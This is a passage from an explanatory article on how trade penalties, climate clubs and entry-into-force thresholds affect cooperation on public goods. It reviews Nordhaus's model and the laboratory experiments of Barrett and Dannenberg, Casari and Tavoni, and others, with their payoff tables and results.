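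The unlinked game is still a prisoners' dilemma, in which a player always earns 3 less by joining. In the linked game with b = 3, a player earns 15 less by joining than by staying out if nobody else has joined, and each other member reduces that disadvantage by 6. The tipping point is therefore 15/6, or 2.5, so joining is the best reply once three others have joined. With b = 1, the disadvantage starts at 7 and falls by only 2 with each other member, so the tipping point is 7/2, or 3.5, and four others must have joined.

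If everybody joins, no one is left to put a tariff on, so everyone gets 22 or 14, the same as when everybody contributes in the unlinked game. Groups that choose the linked game can still reach the first best, unlike groups that chose the 8-point game in 2017. But they risk a split, since a player should join only if she thinks that each of the others will join with a probability above 62.5 per cent when b = 3, or above 87.5 per cent when b = 1.

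Full membership is also more fragile when b = 1. Suppose one of the five members leaves. Each remaining member has three fellow members and gets 11 by staying or 12 by leaving. If a second member leaves, the other three get 8 each but could get 11 by leaving, so the agreement collapses. The player who left first would get 14 by coming back and 13 by staying out, so the group can recover if she returns before anyone follows her.

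With b = 3, one player leaving doesn't change anyone else's best reply. The player who leaves drops from 22 to 13, and the remaining four each get 17 by staying or 14 by leaving. Two players have to leave before any of the others would gain by following.

Groups do badly, though, when only some players join, especially when trade is worth a lot. The next table gives the average payoff per player in the linked game for each number of members.

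| Number of members | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 3 | 17 | 13.2 | 11.8 | 12.8 | 16.2 | 22 |
| b = 1 | 9 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 9.6 | 11.4 | 14 |

With b = 3, a group in which only some players join the treaty does worse on average than one in which nobody joins, even if four of the five have joined. Each contribution adds 5 points to the group's total, but each trade war between a member and an outsider takes away 6. In a group of two members and three outsiders, the two contributions add 10 points, while the six trade wars take away 36. With b = 1, a trade war removes only 2 points. Groups with one or two members then do slightly worse than if nobody had joined, and groups with three or four do better.

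The trade gains that lower the tipping point also increase the loss when a group fails to reach it. When b = 3, fewer players must join before the rest want to, but a group that fails can lose up to 5.2 points per player. When b = 1, it can lose at most 0.6 points per player, but four players must join before the fifth wants to.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus reached a more hopeful conclusion about his proposed climate club, whose members would each keep a domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from outsiders. He divided the world into 15 regions and tried 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined without a tariff. At $12.50 or $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, a tariff of 2 per cent or more was enough for full participation. At $50, a tariff of 5 per cent achieved over 90 per cent of the possible gain.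 At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring every region in, because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price while the cost of facing the tariff stays the same. In the linked game, this corresponds to α − β growing while the gains from trade stay the same.

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate. He proposes to write this into trade law through "climate amendments" that would allow the club's tariffs and forbid countries to retaliate against them. Much depends on this assumption in his example, in which the United States considers joining a club of all the other rich countries with a carbon price of $25. Without a tariff, it would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion. Of the $52.3 billion difference, $15.6 billion comes from escaping the other members' tariffs, and $36.7 billion, or about 70 per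 cent, comes from US tariffs on the remaining outsiders, who would be forbidden to retaliate.

Barrett and Dannenberg complain that Nordhaus's results don't reveal whether countries join because joining is always in their interest or because enough others have joined. His figures suggest an answer for the United States. With a 2 per cent tariff, it would gain $23 billion a year as the only member and lose $10 billion as the only outsider. Both figures exceed the $8.2 billion it would save by free riding at a carbon price of $25, so it would join even if nobody else did. That puts it in the last row of the table for games without retaliation. If outsiders retaliated, it would lose at least some of the $23 billion.

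Governments might have a reason to accept the amendments in advance. In Nordhaus's model, every region prefers a club with modest carbon prices to no club, including regions that would stay out, because they gain more from the members' emission cuts than they lose from the tariff. But a government that agreed beforehand would still do better by retaliating once the tariffs were in place. As the steel dispute shows, the WTO's rules work by letting the injured side impose its own tariffs. To stop an outsider from retaliating, club members would have to threaten more tariffs on a country they were already taxing. In his slides *Coercive Trade Agreements for Climate Change*, Barrett calls the assumption that outsiders wouldn't retaliate implausible and concludes that linking trade to climate policy is less attractive than Nordhaus suggests. Economists have since estimated how much retaliation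 would weaken such a club, and those estimates are covered with the evidence from real trade disputes.

The other disagreement is over how countries reach the better equilibrium. Nordhaus used a computer search that starts with some set of members and randomly picks groups of regions to change sides together. If every region in the group gains, the change stands, and the search continues until it finds no such group. He chose this method because he wanted a club that no group of countries could gain by jointly leaving or joining.

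This search leaves out the hard part of a tipping game, which is getting enough countries to join at once. If nobody has joined, no country gains by joining alone, so real governments could all stay out. The search never settles on that equilibrium, because it will eventually pick a group large enough to take the club past its tipping point, and everyone in that group will gain by joining together. Real governments would have to arrange such a joint move themselves, each unsure whether the others would go through with it.

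Barrett and Dannenberg's model is much simpler than Nordhaus's. All their countries are identical, and they don't model how production moves from countries that cut emissions to countries that don't. Differences between countries could matter a lot. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, studied two groups of countries that differed in fuel demand and in damage from emissions. They found that the threat of a trade embargo sometimes stabilised a global agreement that would otherwise have been unstable. In other cases, the threat was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive.

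### How a threshold makes signing safe

Well before Nordhaus's article, Barrett (1997) found in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* that a credible threat of trade sanctions can sustain full cooperation on a public good if the treaty also has a minimum participation clause. This clause sets an entry-into-force threshold, the number of parties a treaty needs before it binds any of them. If the threat works, every country joins and members never have to restrict trade. Barrett later explained in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that supplying the public good is still a prisoners' dilemma, but the decision to join the treaty comes to resemble a coordination game.

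Barrett and Dannenberg added such a threshold to the linked game, which then has three stages:

1. Each country decides whether to sign.
2. If there are at least as many signatories as the tipping point requires, the treaty enters into force, and they supply the public good and put tariffs on countries that don't. Otherwise they have no obligations.
3. Each country that has not signed decides whether to supply the public good or to stay out and retaliate.

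In the five-player game, the threshold is three signatories if b = 3 and four if b = 1, the lowest numbers that take the remaining players past the tipping point. If b = 3 and three players have signed, each of the other two does better by supplying the public good even if the other stays out, getting 17 instead of 14. So both supply it, and everyone gets 22.

A country never does worse by signing, as long as the countries that haven't signed act in their own interest. If too few others sign, nothing changes, so the country can't end up as the only member, in a trade war with each of the other four. If its signature completes the threshold, the treaty enters into force, the remaining countries join, and everyone is better off. If enough others have already signed, it would have wanted to supply the public good anyway.

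That last condition matters more when trade is worth more. If b = 3 and the two players who haven't signed both stay out by mistake or out of spite, the three signatories get 12 each, compared with 17 if nobody had signed. If b = 1 and the one remaining player stays out, the four signatories get 11 each, compared with 9 if nobody had signed. Raising the threshold to four when b = 3 would guarantee the signatories at least 17 whatever the fifth player did, but two players could then block the treaty, instead of three.

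The signatories also have to stay in the treaty until the others join. When b = 3 and only three players have joined, each of them could raise their payoff from 12 to 15 by leaving. Barrett and Dannenberg assume that they stay, because international law obliges states to perform the treaties they have joined and most treaties require notice before a party withdraws. This assumption is weaker than Nordhaus's because it binds only countries that have chosen to sign, while his binds countries that have refused to join the club.

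A country can ratify a treaty and still fail to comply. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which required it to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent above that target, according to Barrett. Kyoto had no trade penalty, so complying never became Canada's best reply. In a tipping treaty, signatories need to be held to their promise only until enough others have joined, because after that each does better by staying than by leaving.

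Without a trade penalty, a threshold can protect the first signatories, but once the treaty is in force, the countries outside it have no reason to join. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, modelled countries that choose the threshold themselves and found that they end up with a partial coalition. Kyoto's limits also became binding only after enough countries had ratified it, and Barrett thinks this rule did little to change what countries did.

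Even with a trade penalty and a threshold, a treaty can fail because too few countries sign it. A country that expects no one else to sign loses nothing by staying out, since its signature alone would not bring the treaty into force. The threshold removes the danger of joining too early, but enough countries still have to see what they would gain if every country joined.

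## Linking trade to a public good: the 2022 experiment

Barrett and Dannenberg had 120 groups of five vote on whether to play the linked or the unlinked game, to test whether people would choose to link and whether everyone would then join. When a single vote was enough to link, groups tried it early, but many failed to get everyone to join. When linking required a majority, and the members of that majority then had to contribute, groups took longer to try it but almost always succeeded.

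The figures below come from the free 2019 working paper. The *Journal of the Association of Environmental and Resource Economists* published the final version in 2022 behind a paywall, and some figures may differ. In the published abstract, Barrett and Dannenberg report the same main result but emphasize commitment more.

### The design

The players were 600 undergraduates at two German universities. As in the 2017 experiment, they were anonymous and stayed in the same group throughout. Every group began with five compulsory rounds of the unlinked game. It then voted four times on which game to play, with five rounds after each vote, so there were five phases and 25 rounds in all. Everyone saw the votes and, after each round, who had contributed.

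Players again handed in a red card to contribute or a black card to keep their money. In the linked game, handing in a red card also meant joining the agreement, which imposed tariffs on outsiders.

Trade was worth a lot in half the groups (b = 3, "high gains") and little in the other half (b = 1, "low gains"). With high gains, joining the linked game is a player's best reply once three of the four others have joined, while with low gains all four must have joined.

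Players received €1 for every 25 points. With high gains, a player would earn €22 if everyone contributed in every round and €17 if nobody ever did. With low gains, the corresponding amounts were €14 and €9. In both versions, the difference was 5 points a round, or 20 cents.

### Three voting rules

Barrett and Dannenberg combined the two sizes of trade gain with three voting rules, which made six treatments of 20 groups each:

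- **Unilateral:** one vote is enough to link. The group plays the unlinked game only if all five players vote for it.
- **Majority:** linking takes three votes with high gains and four with low gains. Everyone is then free to contribute or not.
- **Multilateral:** linking takes the same number of votes, but players who voted to link must contribute in all five rounds that follow. The others choose freely.

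The unilateral rule represents countries acting on their own. Barrett and Dannenberg compare the majority rule to a legally non-binding decision by the conference of the parties to the UN climate convention. The multilateral rule represents a treaty with an entry-into-force threshold. A player who votes against linking but contributes anyway is like a country that follows a treaty without joining it.

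Under the multilateral rule, a player can leave the agreement only by voting against linking in the next phase. This wait represents a treaty's notice period. For example, President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but no withdrawal could take effect before 4 November 2020.

The majorities are the same as the entry-into-force thresholds in the theory. Under the majority rule, a bare majority is still one player too small to make joining worthwhile for its members, as in the 8-point game of 2017. Under the multilateral rule, the players who voted against linking know that the majority will contribute.

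It also changed what players read. In the payoff table for the linked game with high gains, the worst payoffs for joining (2 and 7) were blank, because nobody could have so few fellow members. The instructions then listed what players who had voted against linking would get with each card. A lone opponent, for example, would get 22 with a red card and 13 with a black one. This may have helped players see that they would earn more by joining, apart from any effect of the commitment itself.

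### How often groups linked, and how well they did

The tables cover only the groups playing the linked game. Each cell gives the share of the 20 groups that linked, the share of players in those groups who contributed, and their average payoff per round. The tables omit Phase 1 because nobody could link in it.

High gains (22 if everyone joins, 17 if nobody does):

| Phase | Unilateral | Majority | Multilateral |
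|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80%, 85%, 18.9 | 35%, 97%, 21.2 | 50%, 98%, 21.4 |
| 3 | 85%, 89%, 21.1 | 60%, 99%, 21.7 | 75%, 99%, 21.8 |
| 4 | 90%, 87%, 20.7 | 70%, 99%, 21.7 | 85%, 100%, 22.0 |
| 5 | 80%, 94%, 21.7 | 85%, 97%, 21.4 | 95%, 99%, 21.6 |

Low gains (14 if everyone joins, 9 if nobody does):

| Phase | Unilateral | Majority | Multilateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100%, 58%, 10.8 | 25%, 86%, 12.4 | 40%, 100%, 14.0 |
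| 3 | 80%, 69%, 11.9 | 45%, 84%, 12.8 | 60%, 97%, 13.7 |
| 4 | 85%, 63%, 11.7 | 45%, 89%, 13.0 | 65%, 98%, 13.7 |
| 5 | 75%, 72%, 12.4 | 40%, 90%, 13.2 | 75%, 100%, 14.0 |

In the compulsory first phase, between 40 and 49 per cent of players contributed. Groups that later stayed in the unlinked game, or went back to it, contributed less on average. With high gains, their contributions ranged from 17 to 45 per cent and their payoffs from 17.9 to 19.3. With low gains, their contributions ranged from 18 to 29 per cent and their payoffs from 9.9 to 10.5.

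When gains were high, 19 of the 20 unilateral groups linked at least once. Of these, 15 coordinated very well and four failed. Nineteen multilateral groups also linked, and almost all of them coordinated well, which the commitment had made likely.

The rules mattered more when gains were low. All 20 unilateral groups linked after the first vote, but fewer than half coordinated successfully, though Barrett and Dannenberg put the failure rate at half in their conclusion. Fifteen multilateral groups linked at some point, and all 15 were linked in the last phase, when all their members contributed and earned the maximum of 14. The five groups that never linked earned 10.2 in that phase.

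Groups linked earlier under the unilateral rule partly because only one member has to choose linkage. If half of all players want to link and groups form at random, 97 per cent of groups have at least one member who wants to link, 50 per cent have at least three, and 19 per cent have at least four. With low gains, significantly more groups linked under the unilateral rule than under the multilateral rule after the first vote. With high gains, the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.096). There was no significant difference in any later phase.

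More unilateral groups tried linking at first when gains were low, even though coordination is harder in that case. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that players were less afraid to try because a failed attempt costs them much less.

### Why unilateral linking failed

In the first phase after a unilateral vote to link, players joined 85 per cent of the time with high gains, well above the 62.5 per cent at which joining becomes worthwhile. With low gains they joined 58 per cent of the time, well below the 87.5 per cent needed. A player who knew only these averages would therefore have been right to join with high gains and stay out with low gains. The contribution rate with low gains later rose to 72 per cent, still below the threshold. But rates varied widely between groups, and a player who could see that everyone in her own group was joining would have done better to join too.

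With low gains, a lone holdout gives up only 4 cents a round, and her absence is enough to make the others want to leave. With high gains, she gives up 36 cents, and the others are better off staying. Barrett and Dannenberg note that groups in experiments on threshold public goods also succeed more often when the threshold is lower.

A few holdouts can wipe out the benefit of linking even when most players join. In phase 2 with high gains, 85 per cent of players in the linked unilateral groups contributed, compared with 37 per cent in the groups that stayed unlinked, but both earned an average of 18.9 points per player per round. With 85 per cent contributing in the unlinked game, players would have earned about 21.3, so trade wars reduced the linked groups' earnings by about 2.4 points. With low gains, the linked groups earned 10.8 in phase 2, less than the 11.3 they had earned in phase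 1, although more of their members were contributing.

The unilateral rule also forces players who voted against linking to play the linked game. In the first round after a group first linked, these players were less likely to contribute than those who voted for linking, by 29 percentage points with high gains and 36 with low gains. With high gains, each additional vote against linking reduced everyone's likelihood of contributing by another 8 points, though this effect was only weakly significant.

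With low gains, a player's decision to join depended on how the group had behaved at the start of the experiment. A player whose four co-players had all contributed in the first round of phase 1 was about 90 percentage points more likely to join than one whose co-players had all kept their money. This makes sense because joining benefits a player only if all four others join, so one co-player known to keep her money is enough to make joining look like a mistake.

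Unilateral groups rarely recovered from failure. Barrett and Dannenberg count 18 cases in which a group linked and failed to coordinate. In 15 of them, the group either kept linking and failing or gave up and returned to the unlinked game. Another vote did little to help, because nobody had to act on it and the players had just seen one another stay out. It was also hard to stop linking, because a group could return to free trade only if all five players voted to. One player who still hoped linking would work could keep the others in a trade war.

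Some of these groups might have done badly under any rule because they happened to have less cooperative members. The experiment can't separate this from the damage done by the failure itself. Contributions in the unlinked game did not differ significantly between the voting rules in any phase, so there is no sign that failing at linking made players less cooperative once they gave up. But this is a weak test, since only four unilateral groups with high gains and five with low gains were playing the unlinked game in the last phase.

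### What commitment adds to a majority vote

Unlike the unilateral rule, the multilateral rule requires a majority and makes that majority contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg added the majority rule to find out which of these two differences matters.

Payoffs under the majority rule did not differ significantly from those under the unilateral rule in any phase, with high or low gains. Majority-rule payoffs were significantly lower than those under the multilateral rule in one phase with high gains and, at the 10 per cent level, in two phases with low gains. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that a multilateral agreement works because it assures each party of what the others will do, not because it lets countries express their preferences or expectations. In the published abstract, they say success requires both a majority and commitment by that majority.

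The data support this more clearly for low gains, where the share of majority groups that linked never rose above 45 per cent. In the last phase it was 40 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the multilateral groups. Between 84 and 90 per cent of players in the linked majority groups contributed. This is close to the 87.5 per cent at which joining becomes profitable, so a player who wasn't sure whether to trust the others had good reason to hesitate.

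With high gains, majority groups that linked did nearly as well without commitment as multilateral groups did with it. In these majority groups, between 97 and 99 per cent of members contributed, and they earned between 21.2 and 21.7. A public vote by at least three players seems to have been enough to get nearly everyone to join. Fewer majority groups than multilateral groups linked in each phase, but by the last phase the difference was small, at 85 per cent against 95 per cent. When joining pays with three other members, commitment mostly seems to have got groups to link sooner, but when joining pays only with all four others, it also determined whether many groups linked at all and whether those that did succeeded.

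The majority treatment with high gains closely resembles the choice between the prisoners' dilemma and the 8-point game in 2017. In both, a group needed three votes to play the tipping game, the tipping point was 2.5 and nobody had to act on their vote. But groups moved to the tipping game much faster in the 2022 experiment:

| Groups playing the tipping game | From round 6 | From round 11 | From round 16 |
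|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 experiment, 8-point game | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| 2022 experiment, majority rule, high gains | 7 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The likely reason is that linking, unlike the 8-point game, costs a group nothing if everyone joins. This comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments also differ in other ways, such as the students who took part and the size of the loss when a group fails.

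### Why some groups held back

Voting to link is safe in theory under the multilateral rule, but half of the multilateral groups with high gains and 60 per cent of those with low gains did not link at the first vote.

As with the prisoners' dilemma in 2017, the unlinked game looks better to a player who doesn't expect the rules to change how people behave. Suppose gains are high and she thinks her co-players will toss a coin to decide whether to contribute in either game. In the unlinked game, two of the four will contribute on average, and she gets 21 by keeping her money. If the group links with a bare majority of three, she must contribute and the two free players toss their coins, so she gets 17 on average. With low gains, the same reasoning gives 13 in the unlinked game and 12.5 in the linked one. Her mistake is to treat the two free players as coin-tossers, since each of them earns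 more by joining. At least 97 per cent of players in the linked multilateral groups contributed in every phase.

The answers to Barrett and Dannenberg's questionnaire fit this explanation. Players in the multilateral groups that never linked had about the same expectations of their co-players in the linked game as in the unlinked one, while players in groups that had linked at least once expected their co-players to behave differently in the two games. But players answered after the experiment, when those who had played the linked game had already seen it work, so linking could have caused their beliefs instead of resulting from them. Also, only six multilateral groups never linked, which leaves 30 players for the first comparison, so a difference in expectations would have to be large to show up.

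The first vote gives better evidence, because everyone had played the same game for the five rounds before it. Under the multilateral rule, players were more likely to vote to link if the others had cooperated poorly. With high gains, a player whose four co-players had all contributed in the first round was 56 percentage points less likely to vote to link than a player whose co-players had all kept their money. With low gains, the estimated difference is 33 points, but it is much less certain, with a standard error of 21. As in 2017, groups that start well have less reason to switch.

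Under the unilateral rule, players who had contributed in the first round were 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to vote to link, though this difference is only weakly significant. The behaviour of other group members had no significant effect on how people voted. Cooperative players seem to have started the linking whether or not the rest of the group was ready to follow.

Not linking under the multilateral rule did much less damage than trying and failing to link under the unilateral one. A group that didn't link at first kept its gains from trade and had a good chance of linking later. Groups became unlikely to switch to linking only if they had played the unlinked game in all of the first four phases.

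### When one vote did as well as a majority

Trying early and sometimes failing can be better than waiting, depending on how often groups fail and how much they earn while they wait. The next table gives the average payoff across all 20 groups in each treatment, with or without the trade link, calculated from the shares and payoffs in the working paper.

| Phase | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
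| High gains, unilateral | 18.9 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 20.9 | 20.3 |
| High gains, majority | 19.8 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 20.9 | 20.4 |
| High gains, multilateral | 20.0 | 21.0 | 21.6 | 21.5 | 21.0 |
| Low gains, unilateral | 10.8 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.8 | 11.4 |
| Low gains, majority | 11.0 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 11.3 | 11.4 |
| Low gains, multilateral | 11.7 | 12.3 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 12.4 |

With high gains, unilateral groups did not earn significantly less than multilateral groups in any phase. About a fifth of the unilateral groups that linked failed, but the others were already earning close to 22 while many multilateral groups were still in the unlinked game earning less than 19. But multilateral groups averaged more in every phase, and with 20 groups per treatment, a difference of half a point could easily go undetected.

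With low gains, the multilateral groups earned significantly more than the unilateral groups in every phase after the first vote, although the difference was only weakly significant in the last three. Earnings were 5 points per round higher if everybody joined than if nobody did. Over the 20 rounds that followed a vote, the multilateral groups captured about two thirds of that gain and the unilateral groups a little under half. The difference was about 80 cents per player over the whole experiment.

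Barrett and Dannenberg also found that the lowest-earning quarter of groups did significantly better under the multilateral rule than under the unilateral one, with both high and low gains. The worst groups under the multilateral rule linked late or not at all, while the worst under the unilateral rule linked and failed. The unilateral rule is therefore riskier, even when average earnings are about the same under both rules.

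Governments can choose how to decide whether to link trade to the public good, but they can't choose how large the gains from trade are, and they may not know whether those gains are high or low. In a 2018 summary of the experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend the multilateral rule for this situation. It does much better if the gains are low and no worse on average if they are high.

### Limits of the design

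Barrett and Dannenberg assumed that trade stays free in the unlinked game. In slides on an early version of the experiment, Barrett explains that cooperation on trade seemed almost certain, and that outsiders would not fight each other because free trade is so appealing. In the 2018 summary, they wrote that linking might start a "trade war". In the working paper, they avoid the phrase for groups that failed, because they had only assumed, not shown, that players would cooperate on trade.

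This assumption probably makes failure less harmful than it would be in reality. Every player got her full gains from trade again as soon as her group voted to return to the unlinked game, whereas real tariffs can outlast the dispute that caused them. On the other hand, if free trade were not guaranteed in the unlinked game either, players would risk less by linking.

In the linked game, a player who contributed by handing in a red card automatically restricted trade with everyone who handed in a black one, and those players automatically retaliated. This makes the unilateral treatment harsher than unilateral action by a real country. When one player voted to link, players who had voted against it had to join the trade war if they wanted to contribute. A real country that imposes a tariff decides only about its own trade, so others could go on cutting emissions without restricting trade.

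All five players were identical, so one tipping point applied to everyone. Casari and Tavoni (2024), in *Climate clubs in the laboratory*, used players of unequal size and let them retaliate if the club penalised them. The club raised cooperation but not the group's total earnings.

As in 2017, the games had neutral names, and the words "trade" and "public good" never appeared. Players saw one combined payoff table for each game, not the separate trade and public good games behind it. This helps to isolate the effect of the payoffs, but it leaves out how people feel about coercion. A government that thinks a trade penalty is illegitimate might stay out even when it would gain by joining, and nothing in the experiment gave players a reason to react that way.

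The software stopped players who had voted to link under the multilateral rule from handing in a black card, whereas a country can break its promise, as Canada did under the Kyoto Protocol. The majority treatments, in which votes were not binding, roughly show what happens without this enforcement. With high gains, linked groups still coordinated almost perfectly. With low gains, far fewer groups linked, and in those that did, a tenth or more of the members did not contribute. A treaty whose members keep only some of their promises would probably perform somewhere between the binding and non-binding cases, so enforcement matters most when trade is worth little compared with the cost of contributing.

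Barrett and Dannenberg tested only cases in which linking trade to the public good creates a tipping game. They leave open whether the gains from trade are large enough for this to happen with climate change.

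## Other experiments that penalise outsiders

In Barrett and Dannenberg's linked game, a group in which everybody joins never pays a tariff, while a divided group pays in every round. A penalty can therefore get more people to contribute and still reduce the group's surplus, which is its total earnings minus the cost of penalties. Other economists have tested penalties with different rules, and in most of their experiments cooperation rose while earnings fell.

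### A climate club of three unequal players

Casari and Tavoni based their laboratory club on Nordhaus's proposal, but let outsiders retaliate and charged members for imposing penalties. They describe the result as a stress test for climate clubs.

The players were 315 students at the University of Bologna, who stayed in the same groups of three for 30 rounds. In each round a player had 12 points and either kept them all or put them all into a public account. The three players stood for nations of different sizes, called Small, Medium and Large. A contribution by Large gave every player 8 points, one by Medium gave 6 and one by Small gave 4. The rates of return given in the paper don't match these numbers, but its payoff formula and reported earnings do. Everyone got 18 points if all three contributed and 12 if nobody did.

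In some treatments, a player who contributed could fine those who had not. Each fine took 1 point from her and 2 points from a Large target, 5 from a Medium one or 8 from a Small one, since trade sanctions hurt small countries most. A fined player could fine her back on the same terms. The last two rows of the table follow from these rules.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points that this player's contribution gives to each player | 4 | 6 | 8 |
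| Points this player loses for each fine | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Payoff if all three contribute | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Payoff from keeping the points while the other two contribute and fine | 10 | 14 | 18 |

If the other two contribute and impose fines, Small and Medium do better by contributing, and Large does equally well either way. If nobody else contributes, all three do better by keeping their points. The club is therefore a tipping game, with one equilibrium in which all three contribute and another in which none do.

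### Taking the club apart

A climate club combines a conditional promise to contribute with a duty to penalise outsiders. To separate the two, Casari and Tavoni ran five treatments with 21 groups each:

- **Voluntary:** players contribute or keep their points, and nobody can fine anyone.
- **Promise:** a player can also promise to contribute if at least one other player does. If nobody else does, she gets her points back.
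- **Fines:** contributors can fine players who kept their points, and those players can strike back.
- **Promise and fines:** players have both options and can use one without the other.
- **Club:** a player who makes the conditional promise must also fine. A club forms if two or three players choose this. The others can contribute without joining, or keep their points.

The promise works like an entry-into-force threshold of two, because it protects a player from contributing alone. The next table gives the share of players whose points ended up in the public account and the average earnings per player per round. The cost of fines includes what players paid to impose them and what retaliation cost both sides.

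| Treatment | Contributed | Earnings before fines | Cost of fines | Earnings after fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 43.5% | 14.76 | none | 14.76 |
| Promise | 40.8% | 14.47 | none | 14.47 |
| Fines | 50.5% | 15.19 | 1.60 | 13.59 |
| Promise and fines | 51.6% | 15.13 | 1.27 | 13.86 |
| Club | 56.5% | 15.37 | 1.63 | 13.74 |

The club had the highest contributions, 13 percentage points above the voluntary treatment, but the difference is only weakly significant (p = 0.07). Casari and Tavoni's headline result is an increase of about 22 points, but this includes promises that never took effect because nobody else contributed, so 13 is the better measure of the club's effect.

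Earnings fell by about 1 point per round, a significant difference (p = 0.03). The abstract understates this, reporting only that the club did not increase surplus. Each extra percentage point of contributions adds roughly 0.06 points to average earnings, so the club would have had to raise contributions by about 27 percentage points to cover the cost of its fines, but it raised them by only half that much.

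The promise alone did not increase cooperation. Casari and Tavoni estimate that more than four in five of the players who made it would have contributed anyway. With the promise, these players no longer contributed alone, and the share of rounds in which nobody contributed rose from 30 to 43 per cent. Fines without the promise raised contributions by 7 points, which is not significant, and significantly lowered earnings.

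### Why players kept paying the fines

Club members avoid paying for penalties only if the threat alone deters outsiders. In the club treatment, players chose the club 593 times out of 1,890. Their choice took effect 427 times, and in 206 of those cases, almost half, the member had to pay to fine somebody who had kept their points. Groups didn't learn to avoid this. In the last ten rounds, players in the club treatment still earned about 0.7 points less per round than those in the voluntary treatment.

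Of the players who kept their points in the club treatment, 60 per cent chose to retaliate if anyone fined them. They chose before knowing whether anyone would, and they lost 1 point for each player they retaliated against. Unlike the outsiders in Barrett and Dannenberg's model, the students in Bologna had nothing to gain in that round by retaliating, though they may have hoped to discourage later fines. Their choices give some support to Barrett and Dannenberg's doubt that outsiders would keep a promise not to retaliate.

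Retaliation can turn a worthwhile small club into a bad one. Suppose that Medium and Large form a club and Small stays out:

- Without fines, Medium and Large each get 14, which is 2 more than if nobody had contributed. Small gets 26.
- If both members fine Small, they each pay 1 point and end up with 13, while Small drops to 10.
- If Small strikes back, Medium ends up with 8, Large with 11 and Small with 8.

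The three players then have 27 points between them, compared with 54 without fines and 36 if nobody had contributed at all.

In this game, Small's contribution also adds nothing to the group's total, because Small gives up 12 points and each of the three players gets 4. A fine that gets Small to contribute therefore raises the cooperation rate but only moves points from Small to the other two. Small earned less per round in the club treatment (12.8 points) than in the voluntary one (15.3), while Large earned slightly more (14.7 compared with 14.3).

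### More cooperation than the payoffs justified

Sanctions can also push contributions past the level that maximises earnings. This happened in an experiment by Grimalda, Belianin and colleagues (2022), *Sanctions and international interaction improve cooperation to avert climate change*, with 768 students, half in Germany and half in Russia. Groups of six played over the internet for ten rounds. Some groups came from one country and others had three players from each.

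Every player received 60 tokens per round and could put up to 50 of them into a common fund. At the end, each group risked a catastrophe that would destroy 75 per cent of every member's savings. The risk fell in proportion to the fund's size and reached zero at 2,100 tokens. In half the groups, players could spend the other 10 tokens each round on sanctions against other members.

Grimalda and colleagues modelled these sanctions on trade sanctions. Everybody could see who had sanctioned whom, and the target's losses grew faster than the amount the others spent. The target lost 1 token if the others spent one, 15 if they spent five and 55 if they spent ten. But there was no agreement to join, so the game had no outsiders. Any player could sanction any other, including a generous one, and the target could retaliate in later rounds. There was also no tipping point in the number of contributors.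 A player who cares only about her own earnings would contribute nothing and never pay to sanction anybody.

Players contributed far more than that, and more again when they could sanction. Without sanctions, the average chance of avoiding the catastrophe was 18 per cent lower. The increase with sanctions was significant in the German groups and in the mixed groups, but not in the all-Russian groups (p = 0.07). Little sanctioning was needed, and players spent only about 7 per cent of the tokens set aside for it. Each token a player lost to sanctions was followed by an increase of 0.42 tokens in her next contribution. Sanctions jumped in the last round, when no one could retaliate any more, so fear of retaliation may have limited them in earlier rounds.

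Average expected earnings were nevertheless lower with sanctions, at 246.8 tokens compared with 263.9. The payoff formula helps to explain why. A player's expected earnings, leaving out the cost of sanctions, depend on how much the group contributes:

| Chance of avoiding the catastrophe | 0% | 60% | 69% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected earnings per player, if all contribute equally | 150 | 273 | 275 | 272 |

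A group does best at 69 per cent, but does almost as well slightly above or below that level. The groups without sanctions were already close to it, so extra contributions could add little, and the sanctions cost both sides tokens. Of the groups with sanctions, 86 per cent went above 69 per cent.

This doesn't prove that the players were worse off. Grimalda and colleagues suggest that most people dislike risk and will give up some expected earnings for more safety. If so, groups with sanctions gained something they valued. The same reasoning would not apply to the Bologna club, where the public good was a payment in points and didn't protect against disaster.

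They also cite earlier research in which sanctions lowered earnings in short games but raised earnings in long ones, because players need time to learn that others will use sanctions. Ten rounds may therefore have been too few. But Casari and Tavoni's groups played 30 rounds and were still losing money on fines at the end, so more time isn't always enough.

### Penalties that miss the outsiders

A penalty makes joining a treaty more attractive only if it falls on outsiders. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) instead tested a treaty that fined its own members, as the Kyoto Protocol was meant to do.

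The 371 participants came from the subject pool of the National University of Singapore and played 18 rounds in groups of three. In each round, each player chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units, and earned 12 points per unit. Each then ran a separate risk of losing everything earned in that round, and the risk grew with the group's total production. A group does best if each player produces 19.2 units, which puts the risk at 33 per cent. Self-interested players would produce 25.8 units each, with a risk of 60 per cent.

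After three ordinary rounds, players in some treatments negotiated an agreement every three rounds. Each pledged a maximum output, the group accepted or rejected the set of pledges by majority vote, and each player then decided whether to join. In the treatments with penalties, a member paid 8 points for every unit above her pledge, and the members shared the proceeds equally. Outsiders neither paid penalties nor shared the proceeds, so they had nothing to retaliate against, and joining never became a player's best reply, however many others joined.

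| | No agreement | Pledges | Pledges with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average production | 23.5 | 23.6 | 24.0 |
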